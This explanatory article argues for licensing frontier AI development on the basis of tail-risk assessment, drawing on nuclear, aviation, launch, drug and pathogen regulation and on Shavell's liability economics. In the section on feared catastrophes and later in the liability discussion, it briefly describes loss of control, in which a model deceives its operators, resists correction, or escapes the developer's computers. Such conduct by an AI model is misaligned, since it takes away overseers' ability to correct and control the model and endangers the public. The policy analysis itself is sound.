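# Licensing High-Risk AI Development on the Basis of Tail-Risk Assessment

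## What licensing and tail-risk assessment are, and why they are combined

Licensing on the basis of tail-risk assessment is a way of regulating activities that could, in rare cases, kill large numbers of people. The law forbids the activity until a regulator permits it, and the regulator permits it only if the applicant shows that the chance of a disaster is small enough. Nuclear regulators work roughly like this. Since 2023, some researchers, legislators and AI executives have proposed licences for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The first proposals covered the licence itself in much more detail than how large a risk should rule it out.

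### The four parts of a licence

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity. It carries conditions, and the regulator can revoke it. Licences under American nuclear law clearly have all three features.

Licensing starts from a prohibition. *Atomic Energy Licenses* in the U.S. Code (2015) bars anyone in the United States from manufacturing, possessing, using or importing a nuclear facility, such as a reactor, without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The prohibition matters most when the regulator is slow or undecided, because the company must wait for a decision instead of going ahead without one. *Permissioning and licensing*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), likewise describes a licence as authorising work "which would otherwise be unlawful".

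The burden of proof then falls on the applicant, as it does under the NRC's rule *Burden of proof* unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. If the evidence is thin or the experts cannot agree, the applicant loses. This may be the most important part of the arrangement for a hazard that nobody understands well, because many safety reviews will end inconclusively.

Permission also comes with conditions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as examples of industries where firms typically need permission to operate and must then report to the government and follow safety rules.

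Finally, the regulator can withdraw the licence. The U.S. Code's *Revocation of licenses* (2021) lists several grounds, including a false statement in the application and a failure to build or run the facility on the agreed terms. The NRC may also revoke a licence over any facts that would have justified refusing it. This ground matters more for rare disasters, because a licensee who has broken no rule can still lose the licence if new evidence shows that the danger is greater than anyone thought.

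A scheme counts as licensing if it has the four parts, whatever the statute calls it. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which governs how American agencies make decisions, defines "license" broadly enough to include permits, certificates, approvals and registrations. In an ordinary registration scheme, a company tells the government who it is and what it is doing, and carries on. Disclosure rules require it to hand over or publish information, such as test results, but also let it carry on. Anderljung and colleagues value both for giving regulators a view of the industry, and treat the enforcement of safety standards as a separate job. A supervisory authority can enforce standards without licences by fining companies that break them, but it acts after the breach. Liability applies later still, once somebody has suffered harm and sued. Smith (2024), in *Licensing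 Frontier AI Development*, traces much of the support for AI licensing to the worry that such a remedy comes too late when the harm could be severe.

A regulator can license an operator or approve a product. To license an operator, it judges whether a company is fit to do dangerous work at all, including whether its security is good and whether it reports accidents. To approve a product, it judges whether that particular product, such as an AI model, is safe. HSE licenses firms to make and store explosives or to strip asbestos, but for pesticides it approves the product. In the United States, the aviation regulator certifies types of aircraft and the drug regulator approves drugs, both on the basis of experiments on the product itself, and a firm may not market the product until it is approved. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for AI, follows this product model. An AI regime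 could require either or both. Approval before sale leaves a gap, because a company can use a model it never sells, and Salvador lists unsanctioned internal use among the main difficulties of the plan.

### Tail risk

Suppose a mining industry kills 100 people every year, while a virus laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people and otherwise kills nobody. The expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's size multiplied by its probability, is 100 deaths a year in both cases (for the laboratory, 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000). Yet hardly anyone would regard the mines and the laboratory as the same problem. Over fifty years, the mines will kill 5,000 people, while the laboratory has about a 99.5% chance of killing nobody.

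Tail risk is the risk from outcomes like the laboratory's accident, which are very unlikely and very severe. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of the field, explained why an average hides it. They rejected the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and instead defined a risk as a list of scenarios in which something goes wrong, each with its probability and the damage it would do. An analyst who reduces the list to one number loses the information that distinguishes the mines from the laboratory. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes a risk by the whole probability distribution of its outcomes.

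The usual way to keep that information is to state exceedance probabilities. An exceedance probability is the chance, usually per year, that a loss is larger than a stated size. For the two invented activities:

| Deaths in one year | Mines | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1,000 | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 100,000 | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |

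A real hazard has many scenarios, so the analyst sorts them by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. For example, the laboratory might also face two smaller accidents, again with made-up figures: a 1 in 100 yearly chance of 10 deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. If at most one accident happens in any year, the yearly chance of more than 500 deaths is 1 in 10,000 for the largest accident plus 1 in 1,000, or 11 in 10,000. Plotting this sum for every level of damage gives a falling line, which Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. When the damage is deaths, engineers call it an FN curve. According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a university textbook, the nuclear industry began using such curves in the 1960s, and many industries now use them both to display risks and to limit them. The tail is the far right of the curve, where *Unexampled Events,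 Resilience, and PRA* places events without precedent.

The enlarged example also has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are likely enough to account for most of the expected harm. The accident with 10 deaths adds 0.1 to the expected yearly toll, the one with 1,000 deaths adds 1, and the one with a million adds 100. Nearly all the expected harm comes from an event that will probably never happen. If the worst accident had a yearly chance of one in 100 billion, it would add almost nothing, and a regulator could concentrate on the smaller ones. Whether a tail is heavy depends on how quickly probability falls as severity grows.

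Kaplan and Garrick distinguished probability from frequency to answer the old objection that nobody can give the probability of something that has never happened. A frequency is a count from repeated trials, which may not exist for a one-off disaster, while they used probability to measure a state of knowledge. They calibrated it with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. An estimate of "1 in 10,000 a year" is therefore meaningful even for an unprecedented catastrophe, but it may not be accurate, and for AI most of the difficulty is in making it accurate.

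### Frontier models and the catastrophes people fear from them

A frontier model starts as a large set of random numbers and acquires its abilities in training, when chips adjust those numbers using enormous amounts of data. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform during training. Lawmakers often use it to define which models a rule covers, partly because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues recommended it only as a first filter. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do, and they conceded that the definition was too imprecise to put into law.

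Development runs through four stages, and a catastrophe could begin at more than one of them. A company first assembles or rents a computing cluster, a site with thousands of specialised chips, and then trains the model there. The third stage is internal use, meaning the company's own use of the model, whether or not the public ever gets access. The last is release, either through a website or other service that the developer controls or by publishing the model itself for anyone to download and alter. Smith treats internal use as part of the stages before and after it, and illustrates how licences might apply with the example of Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A single licence could also cover the whole sequence.

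A rule that applies only at release would miss many risks from unreleased models. Thieves can copy a model as soon as it exists. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers often test models on a small scale and use them internally before any wide release, and that some models may never be meant for the public.

The feared catastrophes are of two kinds, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, someone deliberately uses the model to do harm. For example, a non-expert might design and make a biological weapon, or a criminal group might attack computer systems on a scale it could not have managed alone. In loss of control, the model acts against the intentions of the people running it, perhaps by deceiving them, and they cannot stop or correct it. A risk assessment needs different scenarios for each. The chance of a misuse disaster depends heavily on how many people want to cause one and can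 get hold of the model, so release normally raises it. Loss of control does not require a malicious outsider and could start inside the developer's offices.

### How licensing entered AI policy

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary panel that the government might combine licensing and testing for models above a threshold of capabilities. He preferred such a threshold to one based on computing power, the Washington Times (2023) reported. He also proposed a new agency that would issue the licences and "could take that license away", as quoted in an early piece of criticism, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. *Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its authors came from universities, research institutes, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, firms that might have needed the licences. The paper supported licensing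 only for the highest-risk activities and warned that imposing it on the models of the day could be excessive. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a legislative framework whose main goals included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). By May 2025 Altman's position had moved, and he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

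### Why each half needs the other

The senators' *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), in AGORA's copy, would license companies without requiring an estimate of risk. Companies would register with an oversight body, and licensing would depend on their maintaining programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. A developer could run all of these programmes diligently and find that its model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. The framework sets no level of risk at which the body would have to refuse a licence. An official could check that the paperwork exists or follow instinct, and an applicant refused on instinct would have good reason to complain.

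Regulators could not distinguish the virus laboratory from the mines with a limit on expected deaths, but they could with a limit on tail risk. Suppose, for illustration only, that a regulator refuses to license any activity with more than a one in a million chance per year of killing over 10,000 people. The laboratory would not qualify, because its chance is 100 times that limit. The mines would qualify, and ordinary safety law would deal with their 100 deaths.

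An estimate on its own has the opposite weakness, because it binds nobody. A developer can publish an alarming figure and still release the model. Salvador wrote in 2024 that any American firm could legally train a model of any size while accepting any level of risk. Compulsory testing only partly solves this, because it supplies evidence but not the power to refuse a licence based on that evidence, which has to be legislated separately. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, would make developers submit advanced systems for tests of weaponisation and loss of control before deployment, with penalties for those who did not comply. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the findings would go to developers as feedback and help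 the Energy Secretary design a permanent framework.

Each part of a licence also supports the risk estimate. The prohibition ensures that the assessment comes before the public faces the danger. The burden of proof gives the work to the developer, who knows most about the model and would otherwise have little reason to look hard for evidence of danger. Conditions help keep the estimate's assumptions true. For example, if the estimate depends on the model not being stolen, the licence can require the security to prevent theft. Because people keep discovering new abilities in models after release, Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat the risk assessment when significant new information appears. The power to withdraw the licence allows a regulator to act on the new result.

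Nuclear reactor licensing already combines licensing with tail-risk assessment, and it is still changing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission finalised a new licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The framework's title begins with "Risk-Informed".

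## How other hazardous industries are licensed against rare disasters

Nuclear regulators judge a reactor by two kinds of safety analysis. In deterministic safety analysis, analysts assume that a particular accident has happened and check whether the plant survives it. In probabilistic safety analysis, which Americans usually call probabilistic risk assessment, they try to list every possible accident and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. Regulators apply a mix of both to aircraft makers and launch companies. Regulators of drugs and dangerous pathogens set no numerical limit on the risk.

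### Two ways to test a reactor

A deterministic analysis examines what engineers call design-basis accidents, such as a sudden break in the system that carries cooling water to the reactor core. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the applicant must assume that the break happens, however unlikely it is, and that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The applicant passes only by proving that emergency cooling would still protect the core. The assumptions are pessimistic throughout because a plant that can survive the worst version of an accident should cope with milder ones.

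A probabilistic assessment uses best estimates instead. The analyst starts with an event that could begin an accident and draws an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. The analyst then uses a fault tree to trace each system's failure back to faults in pumps, valves and power supplies, or to human mistakes. The probabilities come from operating records, component tests and expert judgement. A full assessment may cover thousands of sequences of events.

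The two methods can disagree about the same plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and that the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 100. A simple deterministic test assumes that the pipe breaks and one pump fails. The plant passes because the other pump can cool the core. A probabilistic assessment also counts the chance that both pumps fail. If their failures are independent, this happens 1 time in 10,000, so a pipe break followed by the failure of both pumps damages the core once in 10 million years.

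Now suppose that the pumps are in the same room and that water from the broken pipe floods them both in 1 of every 1,000 breaks. The sequence becomes about eleven times as frequent, with a probability slightly above one in a million per year, but the plant still passes the simple deterministic test. Probabilistic assessment, however, cannot include a sequence that nobody thought of. The pessimistic margins of a deterministic analysis may happen to protect against some of those.

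Nuclear analysts divide the probabilistic assessment into three levels. Level 1 estimates the frequency of core damage. Level 2 adds the chance that the containment building fails and releases radioactive material. If containment failed in one of every ten accidents with the flooded pumps, the release frequency would be about one in 10 million per year. Level 3 estimates the harm to people and the environment outside the plant.

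The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply the method systematically. Touzet and colleagues write that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 established its value, because the accident involved a combination of several equipment failures and human errors that had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis.

### American reactor licensing

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant in the United States submits a safety analysis of its design to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's staff review the analysis, an independent committee of experts advises on the hazards, and members of the public can contest the application at a hearing. The company then receives either a permit to build and later a licence to operate, or one combined licence, depending on the route it chose.

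The firm number is on the deterministic side. Under Part 53, the new licensing route of 2026, a design-basis accident must not expose a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area to more than 25 rem of radiation over two hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). (Britain measures dose in millisieverts, and 25 rem is 250 of them.)

The probabilistic numbers have a weaker status. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death or to their risk of dying of cancer. These goals are awkward to apply because checking them takes a Level 3 assessment, so the staff derived simpler benchmarks. NRC (1997) gives the main one as a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Kadak (2008), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a guideline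 value of 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material.

Core damage is a proxy for harm to the public. At Three Mile Island, part of the core melted, but the containment held and the public came to little harm. The benchmark also applies to each reactor separately, so in a fleet of 100 reactors that each just met it, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 1 in 100 each year.

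None of these figures is a strict risk limit, because the NRC does not have to refuse a licence when a plant exceeds one. An NRC policy paper from the 1990s states that the safety goals are for generic use and "not to make specific licensing decisions". In 1997 the agency's expert committee recommended making the core-damage figure a fundamental goal, but a committee member recalled in an NRC transcript that the commissioners had refused by 2000.

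Part 53 gives probabilistic analysis more weight but sets no numerical limit. For accidents outside the design basis, it requires only risk measures and objectives "that are acceptable to" the NRC (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, 2026). The applicant proposes them, according to the law-firm commentary *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings* (Mondaq). This helps companies with unusual reactors, since a core-damage benchmark means little for a design whose fuel is already molten. The drawback is that two applicants could face different limits, and outsiders have no published figure against which to judge either of them.

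### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

Part 53 is one of a series of changes. Congress asked for a new framework in 2019, but the work sped up after President Trump ordered the NRC on 23 May 2025 to revise all its regulations. NEI Magazine (2026) reported that NRC officials expect Part 53 to cut reviews to 18 months or less.

The largest proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, came in July 2026 and ran to 553 pages, according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In response to the president's instruction to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks", it would set thresholds for sorting accidents into those inside and those beyond the design basis. These thresholds would determine which rare accidents a plant must be built to survive and which get a different, graded assessment. The proposal would also let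 a company begin construction, under conditions, as soon as the NRC formally accepts its application for review. This would loosen the basic rule that a company must wait for approval before it proceeds, although a reactor cannot melt down before it is fuelled. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save itself and the industry a total of $1.86 billion.

Other rules, already final, shorten the process:

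- In April the NRC relaxed the hearings that it must hold even when nobody objects, in NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026).
- An October rule lets applicants build on reviews that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already made of a demonstration reactor, according to the NRC.
- Another October rule aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, partly by starting them while the staff are still reviewing the design. Previous hearings often took years, and the standards for a licence stay the same, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

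A smaller change may matter most for tail risk. In November the NRC announced that it would narrow the work of its independent experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to novel designs and issues significant for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule, which the committee's chairman supported, saves effort on familiar reactors, where the committee has least to add. But someone now has to decide in advance which issues are significant, and surprises tend to come from issues that looked routine.

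### Britain's two levels

British law also forbids anyone to install or operate a nuclear plant without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Every site licence carries 36 standard conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). One requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the plant is safe at each stage of its life. The operator writes the safety case and is responsible for it, and ONR's inspectors assess it.

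The inspectors compare the estimated risk with two levels. Above the basic safety level, the risk is unacceptable. Below a much lower level, traditionally called broadly acceptable, inspectors do not press for improvements. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is the underlying legal duty. For a member of the public, the boundaries are a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death per year. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft, applies the same idea to accidents of increasing severity:

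| Accident | Unacceptable above (per year) | No push for improvement below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of 0.1–1 millisieverts to someone off the site | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1–10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10–100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100–1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The last row limits an exceedance probability. The previous section's hypothetical virus laboratory, with its 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, would exceed the unacceptable level by a factor of ten. But the table has no separate rows for 10,000 or a million deaths, so the same limit applies to an accident that would kill 100 people and one that would kill 100,000. A regulator of an activity with a much longer tail could therefore not simply copy the table.

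ONR treats the figures as an aid to judgement with no legal status. An old plant may run above the unacceptable level for a time if its operator can show that no further improvement is practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down. Because the limits are yearly, an operator could make the risk of a short but dangerous job look small by averaging it over a long period. In the draft, ONR tells inspectors that the justification for such a job should not rely solely on this averaging. Where the hazard is high or the risk uncertain, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself.

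For example, the applicant EDF Energy compared its risk estimates with the lower of the two levels in its *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety report for a new British reactor design. It used the result to support its argument that it had reduced the risk far enough.

Britain is revising its framework too, after a government taskforce called for a change in what counts as tolerable, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The draft renames the lower figures from "objectives", which operators could read as targets, to "regulatory focus levels", below which inspectors should stop asking for more. It also raises some of the figures for routine exposure, including the one for a person off the site, which goes from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR (2026) planned to publish the final version by the end of the year and to revisit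 the risk framework after hearing from a government panel on tolerability.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, not for an individual plane. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on a certification basis, which lists the requirements the design must meet, and on a plan that pairs each requirement with a test or an analysis. *Certified Safe* copies both documents in its proposal for AI.

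The famous number in aviation is one in a billion. FAA rules allow a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems only if it is "extremely improbable", and the agency's guidance reads this as a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. The limit applies to each way of failing, not to the aircraft as a whole. Guidance from the European regulator, EASA, sets out the reasoning. Airliners of an earlier generation had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Their systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours, and new designs were to do no worse. EASA then assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and gives each an equal share:

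1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

EASA calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If an aircraft really had 1,000 such failures, each could meet its limit and the aircraft would still be ten times more dangerous than intended.

Aircraft must meet deterministic rules as well as the numerical target. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. An aircraft must also be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, even if the manufacturer can show that its engines almost never fail. Touzet and colleagues give this as the classic case of a requirement that holds regardless of probability.

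FAA engineers and test pilots check the evidence, but the agency delegates much of the work to authorised employees of the manufacturer. This practice was heavily criticised after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Each plane then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. If a defect appears later, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of the type. Since 2013, aviation organisations have also been expected under the international standard to run a safety management system, in which they look for hazards themselves instead of only showing that they comply with rules.

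### Rockets and nuclear payloads

A launch company applies to the FAA with an analysis of where the rocket's debris could fall and whom it could hit. Part 450, the launch rule that the FAA adopted in 2020, limits the expected number of casualties, meaning people killed or seriously injured. With *p* as the probability of each type of failure and *N* as the casualties to expect from it, the limit is:

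*E* = *p*₁*N*₁ + *p*₂*N*₂ + … ≤ 0.0001 per launch

A separate limit protects individuals, none of whom may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty.

Because *E* is an average, the limit on it allows a one in a million chance of 100 casualties as well as a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. Part 450 therefore adds a test of consequences that leaves out *p*, so that a company cannot rely only on a low estimated probability of failure when the failure could be severe. For each phase of flight, the company can show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. If it cannot show this, it generally needs a system for ending the flight before the rocket reaches people, unless the vehicle has a strong enough record of reliability.

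A launch that carries nuclear material goes through another review, and who must authorise it depends on the estimated tail risk. A 2019 presidential memorandum sorted these launches into three tiers. Tier I covered small radioactive sources. Tier II covered launches that carried much more material or a reactor with low-enriched uranium, or that had at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident giving any member of the public a radiation dose between 5 and 25 rem. Tier III covered launches that carried highly enriched uranium, or that had at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident giving any member of the public more than 25 rem. For government missions, the head of the sponsoring agency could authorise the lower two tiers, but only the president could authorise Tier III. An interagency board of safety experts reviewed the analysis for Tiers II and III.

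The memorandum also gave guidelines that allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dose of 5 to 25 rem and a 1 in 100,000 chance of anything higher. A mission could meet every guideline and still need the president's signature. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain estimate, because an error would more often send a mission to the wrong official than let a dangerous one go ahead without review.

### Drugs

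American drug licensing grew out of two disasters. The first was in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company shipped a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. *Certified Safe* recounts that the liquid contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and that more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could go ahead.

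Thalidomide then caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. The 1962 amendments lengthened the review to 180 days, required trials to show that a drug works, and made companies wait for approval before selling it. Previously, a company could sell a drug if the regulator did not object before the review period ended.

A drug company now needs clearance at several stages. It tests a new drug in animals and applies to begin human trials, which the FDA can halt. Phase 1 typically involves fewer than 100 people and mainly tests safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 often between 300 and 3,000. FDA scientists then review the full results, sometimes with advice from an outside committee, and can attach conditions to an approval or later withdraw it.

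The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms and has no general limit on the risk of death. It will approve a cancer drug with side effects that would rule out a headache pill. This approach makes sense partly because the patient who takes the risk also hopes to benefit, and can refuse the drug. People living near a reactor or under a flight path may bear the risk without sharing the benefit, and often can't refuse it.

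Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If a drug kills 1 patient in 10,000, there is only about a 26% chance that even one such death will occur in a trial of 3,000 people. The FDA relies on reports after approval to find the harms that trials miss. That is tolerable when deaths occur one at a time and the agency can withdraw the drug after the first few, but it would not work for a hazard whose first serious accident could be its worst.

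### Research on dangerous pathogens

Laboratory research can cause a disaster even if it never leads to a product for sale, so governments control the research itself. In the United States, anyone who works with a listed agent, such as the Ebola virus, must register with the federal Select Agent Program, pass inspections and have staff vetted. Certain experiments, including some that would make an agent resistant to treatment, also need advance approval. British laboratories need consent from the Health and Safety Executive before starting genetic modification work in the highest-risk class.

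Controls on enhancing viruses that might cause a pandemic have relied more on funding conditions than on licensing. Under a 2017 framework, the US health department reviewed such projects before funding them and weighed the risks against the benefits, with no numerical limit on risk. A 2024 policy would have widened the reviews, but a May 2025 executive order required officials to replace it and to stop funding dangerous work in the meantime. Funding conditions bind only those who take the money, so privately funded research on a virus that isn't on the federal list of regulated pathogens could escape them.

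Scientists have estimated the risk of a laboratory accident starting a pandemic, with very little agreement. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby used data from American high-containment laboratories, which had reported four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. They multiplied this rate by the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely, which published models put at between 5% and 60%. The result was a roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year. They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

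The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory did this kind of work, replied that the general record did not apply to it. He factored in his laboratory's vaccinated staff, protective equipment and quarantine rules, and concluded that an accident leading to onward transmission should happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Much of the gap arises because Fouchier multiplied together the claimed effects of each safeguard instead of using the average record of similar laboratories. Multiplying is valid only if the safeguards don't tend to fail together, as two pumps in the same room would in a flood.

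The US government then commissioned a risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which produced a report of more than 1,000 pages in 2016. Gryphon concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would cause infections. It was better able to assess relative risk, such as whether a particular modification would make an escaped virus worse than the natural strain. If a licence had depended on a limit of one in a million a year, the research would have been ruled out under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but easily allowed under Fouchier's.

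### Features the regimes share

The numerical limits work best where regulators have a unit for measuring harm and a record of small failures. A pump manufacturer can test thousands of pumps, and an airline fleet produces millions of hours of data, so analysts can estimate the probability of a rare accident from more common events. The deterministic tests instead require a design that engineers understand well enough to predict how it will behave under stress.

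Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that all of these fields combine deterministic and probabilistic methods, and they recommend the same for AI. But they point out that the developer of a trained model has no full blueprint of it, so they call for research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe. Pathogen research is probably the closest existing parallel to AI, because it also has poor data and its first accident could be very large. It has also made the least progress toward licensing based on numerical risk estimates.

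| Feature | Where it comes from | What made it workable |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in stages | Drug trials; separate permits to build and operate a reactor | Early stages expose few people and produce evidence for the next decision |
| Deterministic and probabilistic tests together | Reactors and aircraft; launch rules that also cap the consequences of a failure | Known physics, designs that engineers can inspect, and failure records for components |
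| A limit set by public authority | British nuclear levels; aviation's one in a billion; expected casualties in space launch | An agreed unit of harm, and past experience to compare it with |
| Independent review | The NRC's advisory committee; the board for nuclear launches | Experts outside the applicant's control, with access to the full design and a formal role in the decision |

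## Whether AI development should need a licence

Most companies that might injure someone can start work without a safety regulator's permission, and victims can sue if they are harmed. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1984) gives a standard way to decide whether an activity needs more than this. Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation on four points: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, while governments should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

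### Shavell's test

A year earlier, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had put the comparison into mathematics. A company spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as the company spends more, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*)·*h*

A company that worries only about lawsuits minimises something else. It cannot pay out more than its assets, *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*, so its own expected cost is:

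*x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min{*h*, *y*}

The term min{*h*, *y*} is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two formulas are identical, and the company takes the right amount of care without a regulator. If either condition fails, the company takes too little care.

Liability gives a company too little incentive to reduce tail risk, because once the harm exceeds its assets, any further harm costs it nothing. Suppose a hypothetical developer has assets of $500 billion and could cause a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the harm is $10 trillion. A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, saving society an expected $9 billion a year. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, however many people die. Even if the victims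 are certain to sue, the safeguard saves it an expected $450 million a year (0.0009 × $500 billion), so it has no financial reason to buy it.

Larger damages awards cannot solve the problem of companies that are unable to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that when some victims never sue, damages of *h*/*q* restore the incentive to avoid harm, where *h* is the harm and *q* is the probability of being held liable. A company that escapes liability half the time should therefore pay double, but a company that cannot pay *h* cannot pay double either. Shavell also points out that negligence, the usual legal rule, does little to control how much of an activity goes on, because a company pays only if it was careless. He mentions research and development as conduct that courts would struggle to judge. A court can ask whether a developer tested its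 model carefully, but it will rarely ask whether the developer should have trained the model at all, which is the first question for a licensing body.

In the 1983 model, regulation also falls short because the regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard that is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation therefore works better than liability when companies have few assets relative to the harm they might do, when victims seldom sue, or when the companies are much alike. In many other cases combining the two is best, because fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed the minimum standard. If that fear is weak enough, though, adding liability to regulation changes nothing.

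### A frontier-AI catastrophe under the four conditions

Ability to pay is the easiest condition to apply. No developer could compensate the victims of a disaster on the scale of the example. A developer's executives have other reasons to avoid such a disaster that the model leaves out, including prison and their own deaths. But a developer that takes a risk to get ahead keeps the profit while exposing everyone else to the danger too.

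The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of catastrophe. After a biological attack, the victims would have to show that the attack would have failed without the model, though the attacker might have succeeded with a textbook or a rival's model. They would also have to show that the developer could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that courts can apply foreseeability to a technology whose possible uses are as broad as those of human intelligence. Loss of control would be easier to trace if the model escaped from the developer's own computers, and Ball accepts that the developer should then face liability. In either case, a large enough disaster might leave nobody able to sue.

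Knowledge of the risk is the awkward condition for supporters of regulation, because developers know their models best, and in Shavell's model this is the main argument for leaving decisions to them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. It also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. These assumptions fit a licence based on a safety case fairly well, since the developer makes the argument and the regulator decides whether it is good enough. The regulator can also judge each applicant separately, which avoids the uniform standard in Shavell's model.

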